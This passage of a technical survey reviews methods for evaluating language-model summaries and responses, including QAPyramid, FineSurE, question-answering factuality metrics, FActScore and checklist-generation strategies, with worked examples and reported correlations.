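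Zhang and colleagues offer the third step as evidence that this division is reproducible. The two checkers gave the same verdict on 90.7% of questions. They both accepted 89.7%, both rejected only 1%, and disagreed on the remaining 9.3%. If both checkers rejected questions equally often, kappa is about 0.13. Most of the questions were good, but the checkers seldom agreed on which ones were bad. Proving that the division is reproducible would also require showing that a second writer would produce the same questions, which the checkers' approval doesn't show.

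The researchers estimate that writing the questions took 127 hours, checking them another 127, and judging presence 380. Evaluators write the questions for a dataset only once, but they must repeat the presence judgements for every new system. These judgements took about 38 hours per system for only 50 texts.

### Partial credit in the vaccine example

Atomic units often combine a verb with two or more arguments, so a summary that gets one of them wrong scores nothing for the others. QAPyramid gives partial credit. One of its references describes a malaria vaccine for children in Africa that can prevent up to half of cases and that a British firm developed. A summary by the model PEGASUS mentions that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, but not who developed it. The atomic unit "British firm developed the vaccine" is therefore absent. QAPyramid divides the same fact into two pairs, and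 the summary contains one of them. Two other verbs show the same pattern:

| Question | Answer | Present in the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| What did something develop? | it (the vaccine) | Yes |
| What developed something? | British firm | No |
| What was designed? | it | Yes |
| What was something designed for? | use in children in Africa | No |
| What can prevent something? | it | Yes |
| How many can something prevent? | half of cases | No |

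Over the whole reference, the summary contains 1 of 11 atomic units (0.09) but 10 of 16 question-answer pairs (0.63). Partial credit accounts for only four of the ten pairs: the three in the table and one about the vaccine's approval. Two more concern the vaccine's name, which the one matching atomic unit also covers. The remaining four come from the statement that scientists believe the vaccine could be available by October. The summary mentions only a possible recommendation by the World Health Organisation by that date. Liu and colleagues' workers marked the statement absent, but Zhang and colleagues' workers, who were told to judge by meaning, not wording, accepted all four pairs.

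Some partial credit also carries very little information. Almost any summary that mentions the vaccine would pass the question-answer pair "What was designed? It", even if it says nothing about the design.

Partial credit affected 21% of cases across the whole dataset, those in which a summary contained some but not all of a verb's pairs. For all five systems that had both scores, the QAPyramid score was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than the atomic-unit score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, more lenient judging and double counting, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

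### The score and its two penalties

The basic score is the share of a reference's pairs that the summary contains:

QAPyramid = pairs present / pairs in the reference

Extra text can never lower this score, even if it is false, and a summary that copied the whole article would score a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with atomic units and multiplied their score by a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. Zhang and colleagues adapted that penalty and added one for repetition, because language models sometimes produce the same sentence again and again. Text counts as repetitive when the same words occur more than three times in a row.

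repetition penalty = 1 − (length of repetitive text / length of summary)

effective length = length of summary × repetition penalty

length penalty = e^min(0, (1 − effective length / length of reference) / α)

normalised QAPyramid = repetition penalty × length penalty × QAPyramid

The number α controls the severity of the length penalty, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 6. For a 240-word summary with no repetition and a 60-word reference, the length penalty is e^(−3/6), so the summary keeps 61% of its score. If half of the summary is repetitive, its effective length is 120 words and the length penalty is milder, at 0.85, but the repetition penalty of 0.5 reduces the share it keeps to 42%.

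The penalties matter most for Llama-3-8B, the smallest Llama model tested, lowering its score from 0.54 to 0.40 and moving it from fourth place to last. Its summaries averaged 273 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 58 for the references, and at least one repeated the same sentence over and over.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 6 so that the score would no longer rise with length. The correlation between effective length and score dropped from 0.27 to −0.01. This choice assumes that longer summaries do not deserve better scores on average, and the value is tuned to these ten systems. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate quality, which avoids the assumption. Evaluators who use QAPyramid could do the same by reporting the basic score next to the average length.

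### Automating the questions and the judgements

Zhang and colleagues tested automatic methods for writing the questions and for judging presence. A parser based on *QASem*, which Klein, Hirsch and colleagues trained specifically to produce QA-SRL pairs (*QASem Parsing*, 2022), scored highest at writing questions. Its pairs scored 79.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the human-written ones, while GPT-4o's scored 45.9 without examples and 72.2 with five. The parser had an advantage because it was trained on pairs in a similar style, so its higher score doesn't prove that its questions are better than GPT-4o's.

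For judging presence, GPT-4o with five examples had the highest F1 score, 85.0 against the human majority. F1 combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of true yes items found. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, reached 84.9 with one example. Examples helped the small Llama-3.1-8B most, raising its score from 53.8 with none to 84.8 with three. These are all 2024 models, and today's models may well do better.

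The models were also given only a question-answer pair and the summary, while the human judges had the reference too. The reference would have shown what "it" meant in a pair such as "What did something develop? It". When Zhang and colleagues added the reference in an early experiment, the results got worse.

QAPyramid also introduces two automatic versions of its score. In one, people write the questions and GPT-4o judges whether the summary contains the answers. In the other, the parser writes the questions and GPT-4o still does the judging. The table compares both versions with the fully human QAPyramid score. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so each system-level Kendall figure can be converted into the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

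| Method | System-level Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order | Text-level Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAPyramid, human-written questions | 0.956 | 1 of 45 | 0.630 |
| QAPyramid, fully automatic | 0.733 | 6 of 45 | 0.549 |
| Lite3Pyramid | 0.689 | 7 of 45 | 0.558 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.556 | 10 of 45 | 0.500 |
| G-Eval, a single mark from GPT-4 | 0.422 | 13 of 45 | 0.366 |

With human-written questions, the automatic score ordered 44 of the 45 pairs correctly, since (44 − 1)/45 is 0.956. It had an advantage because it used the same questions as the human score, but the result is still useful to an evaluator who already has the questions and wants to test a new system without paying for another 38 hours of judging.

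The evidence for the fully automatic version is weaker. At system level, it ordered one more pair of systems correctly than Lite3Pyramid, an earlier automatic method that also extracts its units by semantic role labelling. At text level, it scored slightly lower, at 0.549 against 0.558. Among the five older models, it put two of ten pairs in the wrong order, while Lite3Pyramid put none. These results come from 50 texts and ten systems, some with almost identical human scores, so they don't show which method is better.

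### Where the questions fail

QA-SRL generates questions only about verbs. A sentence such as "Mill Street library closure until September" has no verb, so it produces no questions, and a summary gets no credit for including that information. *QASem* can also generate questions about nouns that describe actions, such as "closure", but QAPyramid doesn't use this feature. *QA-Noun* (Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the facts that nouns carry. Together with QA-SRL, its questions divide text more than twice as finely as FActScore, which splits text into short factual statements. Adding them to QAPyramid would cover the facts it misses but make the list of questions much longer.

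Questions can also lose a negation. In one reference, Bayern Munich's manager, Pep Guardiola, had yet to commit his future to the club. The resulting questions include "Who will commit something?" and "What will someone commit?", with the manager and his future as the answers. A summary that wrongly stated he had committed could pass both. One of the atomic units also loses the negation. It reads "his future is committed to the German giants", so an accurate summary would fail it.

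Another problem is double counting, which occurs when one verb depends on another. A reference about a legal dispute mentions that Nick Loeb wants to prevent his former partner from destroying their embryos. "Want", "prevent" and "destroy" each get their own questions, seven in all, for one piece of information. One summary passed 12 of the 20 question-answer pairs, and seven of those 12 came from this clause. In the list of atomic units, the same clause accounts for two of nine.

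Since every pair counts equally, minor details can also outweigh important content. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the results for each verb before combining them. This would stop a verb with many arguments from dominating, but it wouldn't prevent double counting. In the Loeb example, it would only raise the score from 0.60 to 0.63, because the same clause would still supply three of the reference's eight verbs.

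QAPyramid's most serious limitation is that it depends on one reference. It defines units better than the Pyramid method does, but it lacks the weights that showed which units mattered. Zhang and colleagues tested the fully automatic version on SummEval, a dataset in which people rated the relevance of summaries without seeing a reference. Its system-level Kendall correlation with those ratings was −0.03 with one reference and 0.07 with several, so it was practically useless for predicting them. With several references, it averaged over them rather than giving more weight to content that recurred.

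Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in task, since their score measures overlap with a reference and the SummEval raters were free to value other content. That is plausible, but it means a high QAPyramid score shows agreement with one writer's choices and may be a poor guide to what readers want. Liu and colleagues found that raters can score the references themselves poorly. Raters who saw only the articles gave the CNN/DailyMail references an average of 2.94 out of 5 for covering the important information, below all four systems in the comparison, of which GPT-3 scored highest at 3.76.

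### Content units since 2025

Recent studies still define units in their own ways. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) turns references into questions to evaluate sign language translation. Its units are phrases copied word for word from the reference, each naming one component such as an action, a quantity or a negation. Treating negation separately should help with errors like the one in the Guardiola example. The automatic extraction missed little content in a small human check, but it sometimes included words with only a grammatical function.

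The name "Pyramid" is now also used for quite different methods. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 writes the units from the source documents, without a human reference. The score therefore measures how much of the source a summary covers, whereas the original pyramid was meant to reflect what several people independently thought worth including.

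For some purposes, dividing the text may be unnecessary. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2026) compared three ways of finding missing facts: splitting texts into short statements, extracting question-answer pairs, and asking a language model directly what was missing. Asking directly worked surprisingly well compared with the more complex methods, but its results were less robust, less detailed and harder to interpret.

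## Checking a summary against its source: FineSurE and the methods before it

QAPyramid's questions come from a reference, so a false statement doesn't lower a summary's score except by taking up space. To find false statements, an evaluator has to start from the summary and look for support in the source. FineSurE has a language model do this for each sentence. It then checks what the summary omits using a list of *keyfacts*, short sentences that each state one piece of key information. Two earlier approaches were comparing answers to questions and splitting text into single facts.

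### Comparing answers from the summary and the source

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reasoned that a question about an accurate summary should have the same answer in the source. Their metric, QAGS, has four steps:

1. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A language model writes questions to fit those answers, and QAGS keeps 20 of them.
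3. Another model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. QAGS scores each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the results.

In the library example, one question might be "When will the library reopen?" The answer is November in the summary and September in the notice, so the pair scores 0.

On CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with human judgements of accuracy, against 0.297 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries that reword their articles more heavily, it reached only 0.175. Wang and colleagues then checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand and found three kinds of error that make accurate summaries look unfaithful. The answering model got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it read the article, and another 8.75% of the questions made no sense. In 8% of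 cases, both answers were right but were worded too differently to match. For example, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" both correctly answer "Where were the birds found?" but share no words.

QAGS can't detect omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, therefore added questions written from the source. A classifier gives each of these a weight, which it learns from the details that human summaries tend to keep. The metric has two parts:

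precision = average word overlap between the two answers, over questions from the summary

recall = weight of the source questions that the summary can answer / weight of all source questions

QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall depends only on whether the summary offers an answer, so the wrong reopening date would still count as covering the question about reopening. On SummEval, the score combining precision and recall correlated less strongly with human ratings of factual consistency than precision alone did (0.420 against 0.465). For relevance, the combined score did slightly better than recall alone (0.392 against 0.376).

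In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared different models for each step of the pipeline. Their best combination uses a trained model to compare answers instead of counting shared words, and gives 0 to any question the source can't answer. It beat earlier question-based metrics by an average of 14% on a benchmark of six datasets.

Even when these metrics score a whole summary well, they may not find the actual mistake. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) showed that questions often inherit errors from the summary. In the library example, a model might ask "Which library will close from 3 March until November?" The notice mentions no such closure, so the question has no answer, and the metric marks "Mill Street library" as wrong although it is right. On one set of XSum summaries, 93.1% of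 QAFactEval's questions about inaccurate summaries repeated information missing from the source.

Kamoi and colleagues found that a much simpler method, which flags every noun, number, adjective or pronoun that doesn't appear in the source, located errors better than question-based metrics on all three test sets they used. Human-written questions didn't solve the problem, because a short question is often too vague and a longer one is likely to repeat an error from the summary. Question-based metrics also miss errors outside names and noun phrases, and these errors made up about a quarter of the wrong words.

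### Splitting a text into facts

*FActScore* (2023) checks statements directly, without any questions. It splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and looks for support for each one in a chosen source of knowledge. The score is a simple share:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

The library summary might yield five facts: the council voted to close the Mill Street library, the closure is for repairs, it begins on 3 March, it lasts until November, and residents can keep borrowed books until the library reopens. Only the November date is wrong, so the score is 4/5, or 80%.

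*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind this formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. Equal weight is hard to accept here because a wrong reopening date could send someone to a closed library, while a wrong reason for the closure would do little harm. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts, and requests the model declines to answer don't count.

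### FineSurE's two checks

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) combines a check for false statements in a summary with a check for missing information, and scores them separately. A language model does each check with a separate prompt.

For fact checking, the judge receives the source and the summary's sentences. For each summary sentence, it writes one sentence of reasoning and then chooses one of nine categories. Seven are types of error that Song and colleagues took from FRANK, a dataset of human-labelled summaries. The other two are "other error" and "no error". The table illustrates the seven types with invented errors about the library.

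| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of context | The source doesn't contain the information | The repairs will cost £2 million. |
| Entity | The wrong person or thing takes part | The council voted to close the Mill Street school. |
| Predicate | The verb doesn't match the source | The council voted to demolish the library. |
| Circumstance | A detail such as time or place is wrong | The library will be closed until November. |
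| Coreference | A word such as "it" points to the wrong thing | A mobile library will visit the square. It will close on 3 March. |
| Discourse link | Two statements have the wrong order or causal link | The library is closing because a mobile library will visit the square. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning | The library until repairs voted closing. |

For keyfact alignment, the judge receives the keyfacts and the numbered sentences of the summary, but not the source. It decides whether the summary implies each keyfact and, if so, lists the sentences that convey it. Three scores follow from the two checks:

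faithfulness = sentences with no error / sentences in the summary

completeness = keyfacts found in the summary / keyfacts in the list

conciseness = sentences that convey at least one keyfact / sentences in the summary

The paper's example has a three-sentence summary and four keyfacts. One sentence is free of errors, so faithfulness is 1/3. Three keyfacts appear in the summary, so completeness is 3/4. Two sentences convey a keyfact, so conciseness is 2/3. Since only one sentence is correct, at least one of those two contains an error but still counts toward conciseness. The three scores therefore belong together, because conciseness alone could reward a misleading sentence.

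Conciseness is also a rough measure of brevity, because a 60-word sentence scores as well as a 10-word one if both convey a keyfact.

Song and colleagues prefer people to write the keyfacts, because what matters most depends on the subject. A medical summary should include the symptoms and the recommended treatment, while a summary of a sales call should include the customer's problem and what happened about it. If no human-written list exists, GPT-4 splits a reference summary into at most 16 keyfacts, following nine examples that show how small each keyfact should be.

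### Faithfulness: no clear gain over older methods

Song and colleagues tested the faithfulness score on FRANK, which contains 2,246 news summaries from nine systems. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as judge, FineSurE had a balanced accuracy of 86.4% in detecting whether a sentence contained an error.

The FineSurE paper also compares its method with other metrics on whole summaries. The main comparison is with G-Eval, in which a language model reads the source, the summary, a criterion and a list of evaluation steps, then gives a score on a scale such as 1 to 5. G-Eval scores faithfulness, coherence, relevance and fluency this way.

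| Method | Text-level Pearson | Text-level Spearman | System-level Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineSurE | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.950 |
| G-Eval | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.950 |
| QAFactEval | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.933 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.384 | 0.315 | 0.947 |

The paper claims that FineSurE significantly outperforms question-based metrics at every level, but QAFactEval has the higher Pearson correlation. FineSurE, G-Eval and QAFactEval are about equally good at scoring whole summaries. The system-level results are even less informative, because ROUGE-2 ranks the nine systems almost as well as FineSurE does. The systems were probably easy to tell apart.

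Unlike the other metrics in the comparison, FineSurE gives a verdict on each sentence. Its verdicts on the type of error are much less reliable. GPT-4 identified the right type 42.2% of the time, averaged over the seven types, compared with 14.3% for random guessing and 29.1% for a smaller model that the researchers trained for this task. GPT-4 recognised 63.7% of entity errors but only 19.4% of discourse-link errors.

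The nine categories don't seem to help with detection either. With Llama 3 70B as judge, a plain yes/no question about each sentence gave 92.9% balanced accuracy, and the full prompt with categories and reasons gave 92.0%. An evaluator who only needs a faithfulness score can use the simpler question.

### Completeness and conciseness: a gain that comes largely from the keyfacts

For the other two scores, Song and colleagues used REALSumm, a dataset of 2,500 CNN/DailyMail summaries from 25 systems. Its annotators had already split the reference summaries into keyfacts and marked which ones each system's summary contained. To get a human conciseness score, Song and colleagues had three more annotators mark which sentences in the systems' summaries conveyed at least one keyfact.

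| Method | Completeness, text-level Pearson | Conciseness, text-level Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human keyfacts | 0.688 | 0.505 |
| FineSurE, machine keyfacts | 0.571 | 0.438 |
| G-Eval, human keyfacts | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.387 |
| G-Eval, original | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| G-Eval, reworded criteria | 0.301 | 0.284 |

The main comparison, in which FineSurE far outscored the original G-Eval, was unfair to G-Eval. G-Eval doesn't score completeness or conciseness, so Song and colleagues used its scores for coherence and relevance instead, even though a coherent summary can leave out half of the keyfacts.

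An appendix to the paper has a better comparison, in which rewording G-Eval's criteria to ask for completeness and conciseness didn't help. Giving G-Eval the human keyfacts raised its completeness correlation from 0.314 to 0.546, which closes about 60% of the gap to FineSurE. The list of keyfacts therefore contributed more than checking them one by one. The rest of the gap may come from checking each keyfact separately, or from G-Eval's five-point scale, which is coarser than a percentage.

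Even ROUGE-1 beat the original G-Eval. This is less surprising because the human completeness score is the share of the reference's content that a summary contains, which favors any method that uses the reference, directly or through keyfacts. G-Eval had to judge from the article alone which content was important.

Like QAPyramid's score, FineSurE's completeness score therefore measures agreement with a reference, which may not be what readers want. Conciseness depends on the reference too. If the reference left out the mobile library, a summary with a sentence about it would score lower on conciseness, even if the resident had asked where to borrow books. How a model divides the reference into keyfacts also matters. GPT-4's keyfacts came from the same references as the human ones, yet using them lowered the completeness correlation by 0.117.

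Given a fixed list of keyfacts, the matching works well. FineSurE's yes/no answers on single keyfacts agreed with the human answers at an alpha of 0.65, close to the 0.66 among the annotators themselves. Prompt wording affected keyfact matching more than fact checking. With Llama 3 70B as judge, step-by-step instructions raised the completeness correlation from 0.658 to above 0.75, but also asking for a reason lowered it to 0.664.

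### One error or five

A sentence with one wrong detail lowers FineSurE's faithfulness score as much as a sentence with five. The score also depends on how the summary is divided into sentences. The library summary has one correct sentence and one with a wrong date, so its faithfulness is 50%. If the model had joined the two sentences with "and", the score would be 0%, even though the facts would be the same. Counting atomic facts gives 80% in both cases.

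Checking a summary fact by fact has its own drawbacks. A model has to extract the facts correctly, and a summary can dilute a serious error by adding trivial details that are true. Splitting the summary may also hide errors in how it connects the facts. "The library is closing" and "A mobile library will visit the square" are both true, so a judge that sees them separately won't notice that the summary wrongly presented one as the cause of the other.

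Verdicts on sentences may be precise enough for revising a summary. *ReFeed* (2025) gives a model FineSurE's verdicts on each sentence and keyfact as feedback for rewriting.

### Retests in other domains

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE only on news. Members of the same group then built *UniSumEval*, which covers nine domains, and MSumBench. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced MSumBench with 150 documents in English and Chinese, including news, medical papers, government reports, booking conversations, meetings and interviews.

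MSumBench no longer depends on one writer's reference summary for each document. Min and colleagues studied human summaries to identify the categories of information each domain usually requires, such as decisions and proposals for meetings. GPT-4o then extracted keyfacts from the source document and sorted them into these categories, and three models voted on which to keep. About a third of the resulting keyfacts were absent from the lists produced by *UniSumEval*'s general-purpose method. Two experts preferred the new lists roughly three times out of four. But completeness still depends on someone's idea of what a meeting summary should contain. MSumBench also counts all keyfacts equally even though they differ in importance, a problem *UniSumEval* (2024) acknowledges in its own method.

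Four language models from 2024 then scored the summaries with FineSurE's three percentages. On the English summaries, their text-level correlations with human scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 for completeness, about the same as on REALSumm. For faithfulness, they ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, well below the 0.833 on FRANK. Faithfulness correlations on the Chinese summaries were lower still, at 0.41 to 0.59. Newer summaries may be harder to check because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes.

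The results for single domains are too inconsistent to rely on. One table gives FineSurE with GPT-4o a correlation of 0.42 for the faithfulness of news summaries. Another gives an average of 0.72 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task. If 0.72 is a plain average of the two models' correlations, Claude's would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

Human labels for faithfulness are also less certain than those for completeness. MSumBench's annotators had an agreement (alpha) of 0.79 when matching keyfacts but only 0.58 when checking facts. For UniSumEval, annotators saw a language model's verdict before giving their own. Two experts later rechecked a sample. Against the experts' labels, the annotators' balanced accuracy was 80.1%, and about 95% of their wrong labels matched the model's suggestion. For MSumBench, annotators instead read one model's argument for the sentence, another's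 argument against it, and a third's assessment of both. Their balanced accuracy was 92.8%, but the summaries were different, so the new procedure may not explain the whole improvement.

### Newer judges and longer sources

FineSurE's sentence-level results on FRANK improved with better judges, though even these date from 2024. GPT-4o detected errors with a balanced accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 86.4% for the older GPT-4, and named the right error type 52.6% of the time.

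The most recent study, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares 28 models on OmniCSEval, a benchmark of 1,800 conversations ranging from short chats to screenplays and meetings of up to 32,000 tokens. The benchmark keeps FineSurE's keyfact matching but measures faithfulness using atomic facts. Gemini 3 Pro extracted the keyfacts from the conversations and reviewed its own list, and four of the researchers decided whether to restore the ones it had rejected. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the summaries into 1.1 million atomic facts. Three other models checked that each fact came from its summary, and the researchers discarded the 0.22% that failed.

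Six graduate students labelled the facts and keyfacts for 120 summaries, and Zhou and colleagues compared seven judges with those labels. They measured keyfact matching by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes and no answers.

| Judge | Keyfact matching, macro F1 | Fact checking, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.958 | 0.871 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.946 | 0.853 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.953 | 0.805 |
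| GPT-4o | 0.935 | 0.774 |

All four judges match keyfacts well, but they differ much more in fact checking. This is probably because a judge can match keyfacts by comparing short sentences but may have to search a long conversation to check a fact. Only 40 of the 120 test summaries came from screenplays and meetings, the two longest kinds of conversation, so the evidence on long sources is limited.

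GPT-4o scored 77.4% on these facts and 91.8% on FRANK's sentences, but the gap doesn't show that sentences are easier to check, because FRANK's summaries came from older systems and much shorter sources. The main reason to count facts is that it treats long sentences more fairly, not that it has been shown to improve accuracy.

Benchmarks also differ in the unit they use. MSumBench still checks faithfulness by sentence, while OmniCSEval uses facts for faithfulness and sentences for conciseness. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) counts facts for both, and treats a fact as relevant if it appears in one of the story's reference summaries. This measures conciseness more precisely but makes the score depend on reference summaries again.

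Newer judges' main weakness in fact checking is probably that they miss errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored the whole OmniCSEval benchmark, accepted about 95% of all facts. If it was as accurate there as on the test summaries, it must have accepted nearly all the supported facts and missed between 21% and 26% of the unsupported ones. By Collot and colleagues' formula, a balanced accuracy of 0.871 would make the measured differences between systems about a quarter smaller than the true ones. The 28 models' faithfulness scores all fall between 91.0% and 96.4%, so small differences among them are weak evidence of which model is more accurate.

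## Writing yes/no questions for any task

QAPyramid and FineSurE get their questions from a reference or a source, but many requests come with neither. Suppose an Eastbrook resident asks a language model for this:

> Write an email to Eastbrook council asking for a Saturday stop for the mobile library. Give two reasons, be polite and keep it under 120 words.

A task such as writing an email has many acceptable answers and no source document to check them against. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements published methods, sorts the ways of writing questions for such tasks into five strategies. They differ mainly in what the question writer looks at. The items in the table are invented.

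| Strategy | Starting material | One checklist for | Possible item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The instruction | Each input | Is the email under 120 words? |
| Contrastive | Better and worse answers | Each input | Is the email free of made-up statistics? |
| Deductive | Named qualities, such as clarity | The whole collection | Does the request come before the background? |
| Inductive | Reviewers' comments | The whole collection | Does the email say what the writer wants done? |
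| Interactive | Remarks from people and models thinking aloud | The whole collection | Would a stranger to the area understand every place name? |

### Direct: turning the instruction into questions

The simplest strategy is to write a question for each thing the instruction requires. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for 500 instructions. A subject expert wrote the questions, and a second expert checked them. An instruction entered the benchmark only when both experts agreed that it sounded natural and that each question was clear and covered a single requirement. The researchers also labelled every question by the kind of requirement it tested: content, language, style, format or number.

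This produced 2,250 questions. The 252 easier instructions, taken from earlier research, average 2.7 questions each, and the 248 harder ones, which were new, average 6.3. One of the harder instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" If even one review has two sentences, the answer is no, because Qin and colleagues count any deviation as a failure.

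Using two experts per question is expensive, and some questions are still flawed. One of the easier instructions asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and the corresponding question is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people can't agree on what "helpful" means. In the hotel-review checklist, one question covers both the number of reviews and whether they come from ten different customers, so a "no" doesn't show which requirement the generated text missed.

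TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the experts with a language model. It needs only the instruction and a single model call, so it works for any request at almost no cost. But Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues warn in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) that the model may simply repeat the instruction as questions. For the Eastbrook email, the questions would probably cover the two reasons and the word limit but not whether the email mentions a made-up petition.

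Other direct methods give the question writer more help. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of real user requests, combines checklists from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to reduce the bias of relying on one model. The researchers reviewed the checklists by hand, and each request has five to ten questions. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows the question writer a reference answer as well as the instruction. A reference can reveal requirements the user didn't state, but it also makes the questions depend on its writer's choices, as in QAPyramid.

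RocketEval is mainly meant to make judging cheaper. Once the checklist is written, a small model answers its questions, which Wei and colleagues say cuts the cost of large evaluations more than fiftyfold. Using a small model also addresses concerns about privacy and reproducibility.

### Contrastive: asking what separates good answers from bad

Viswanathan and colleagues define a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail. To find such requirements, their candidate-based method looks at actual responses:

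1. Four small models of different sizes answer the instruction, which gives a set of responses of varying quality.
2. A much larger model reads them and lists all the ways in which a response could fail, in the form of yes/no questions.
3. The same model rates the importance of each question from 0 to 100.

The researchers applied this method to 130,000 real requests. For the request to make a sentence with "dense", the checklist has two items: whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence. The second item is useful because a small model can easily use the word in a garbled sentence, a failure the instruction doesn't mention.

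This method takes more compute than a direct one because it needs extra responses, though small models can produce them with little compute. When the researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred the candidate-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%.

A contrastive method can still miss faults that appear in none of the responses it compares. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model to pass their checklists, it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They therefore added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and suits the context. This item covers the fault but breaks their own rule that an item should test only one thing.

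In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) search for missing items more systematically. In what they call negative probing, a model writes the weakest plausible response that still passes every item on the current checklist. A reviewer model, which sees the response but not the checklist, lists its faults, and another model call turns the relevant ones into new items. Completeness probing works the same way but starts with a response meant to be ideal.

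One example is a question about whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available in a rural Nigerian village. The first checklist had 19 items, including several about leaving injections to trained staff. Negative probing showed that a response could pass all 19 without distinguishing the gels and creams sold in pharmacies from the injections used for stitches. That distinction matters to someone deciding whether to travel, and it became a new item.

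### Deductive: dividing a named quality

Direct and contrastive methods write new questions for every instruction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, instead write one checklist for each quality and apply it to every text in a collection. Their method has four steps:

1. People choose the qualities and divide each into sub-aspects. For summaries, fluency covers formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
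2. People write at least one yes/no question, called a seed, for each sub-aspect.
3. GPT-4o expands the seeds in two separate ways. *Diversification* adds questions from other angles, and *elaboration* adds more specific ones.
4. GPT-4o removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality, or for which a yes would not mean a better text.

The table shows the number of questions at each stage for SummEval, the set of rated news summaries.

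| Stage | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Added by diversification | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Added by elaboration | 13 | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Removed by the filter | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Final checklist | 23 | 29 | 33 | 26 |

People therefore write only 15 questions to get a checklist of 111, and they write them once for the whole collection. Lee and colleagues had people choose the sub-aspects because models often strayed from the benchmark's definitions. But people can also choose debatable standards. One seed question for relevance is whether the summary uses the same terminology or jargon as the source, so a good summary in plain English would lose marks.

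The expansion also creates overlap. In the paper's example, the seed "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leads to a more specific question about whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, so a text with one misspelt name fails both. Diversification turns the same seed into a question about incomplete sentences, which is already a seed, word for word, for another sub-aspect of fluency.

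The filter is meant to catch such repetition, but it removed only 11 of 122 questions for SummEval and 1 of 106 for a dataset of conversations. Filtering hardly changed agreement with human marks. The evidence doesn't show whether the questions needed little filtering or GPT-4o kept too many of its own questions.

### Inductive: generalising from reviewers' comments

A deductive checklist reflects what its designers think matters. Evaluators who have feedback on similar texts can start from actual complaints instead. Suppose council staff have commented on emails from residents: "I had to read to the end to find out what she wanted" and "What is he asking us to do?" A model could turn both comments into one item, "Does the email say what the writer wants the council to do?"

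Zhou and Tan adapted this strategy from their earlier work on AI-written clinical notes. They tested it on authors' replies to reviewers at a machine learning conference. The input was 1,000 sentences in which reviewers pointed out weaknesses. The library turned these into candidate questions about common concerns, merged duplicates, filtered the rest and selected a final set.

The method takes little work if the comments already exist, for example in a company's support records, but otherwise somebody has to collect hundreds of them. Comments also cover quality unevenly, because reviewers mention what bothered them in the texts they happened to read. A serious but rare fault, such as a threat in an email to the council, might never come up.

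### Interactive: listening to people and models think aloud

InteractEval (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2025) collects remarks made specifically to write a checklist. According to Zhou and Tan, people and language models think aloud while evaluating sample texts for a named quality. The method then groups similar remarks and turns the groups into yes/no questions.

A participant thinking aloud while reading the Eastbrook emails for clarity might say, "It says the usual stop, but I don't know where that is." This could lead to the item "Would a stranger to the area understand every place name?" People might not bother to mention such a small hesitation in a written review, so thinking aloud may reveal problems that inductive methods miss.

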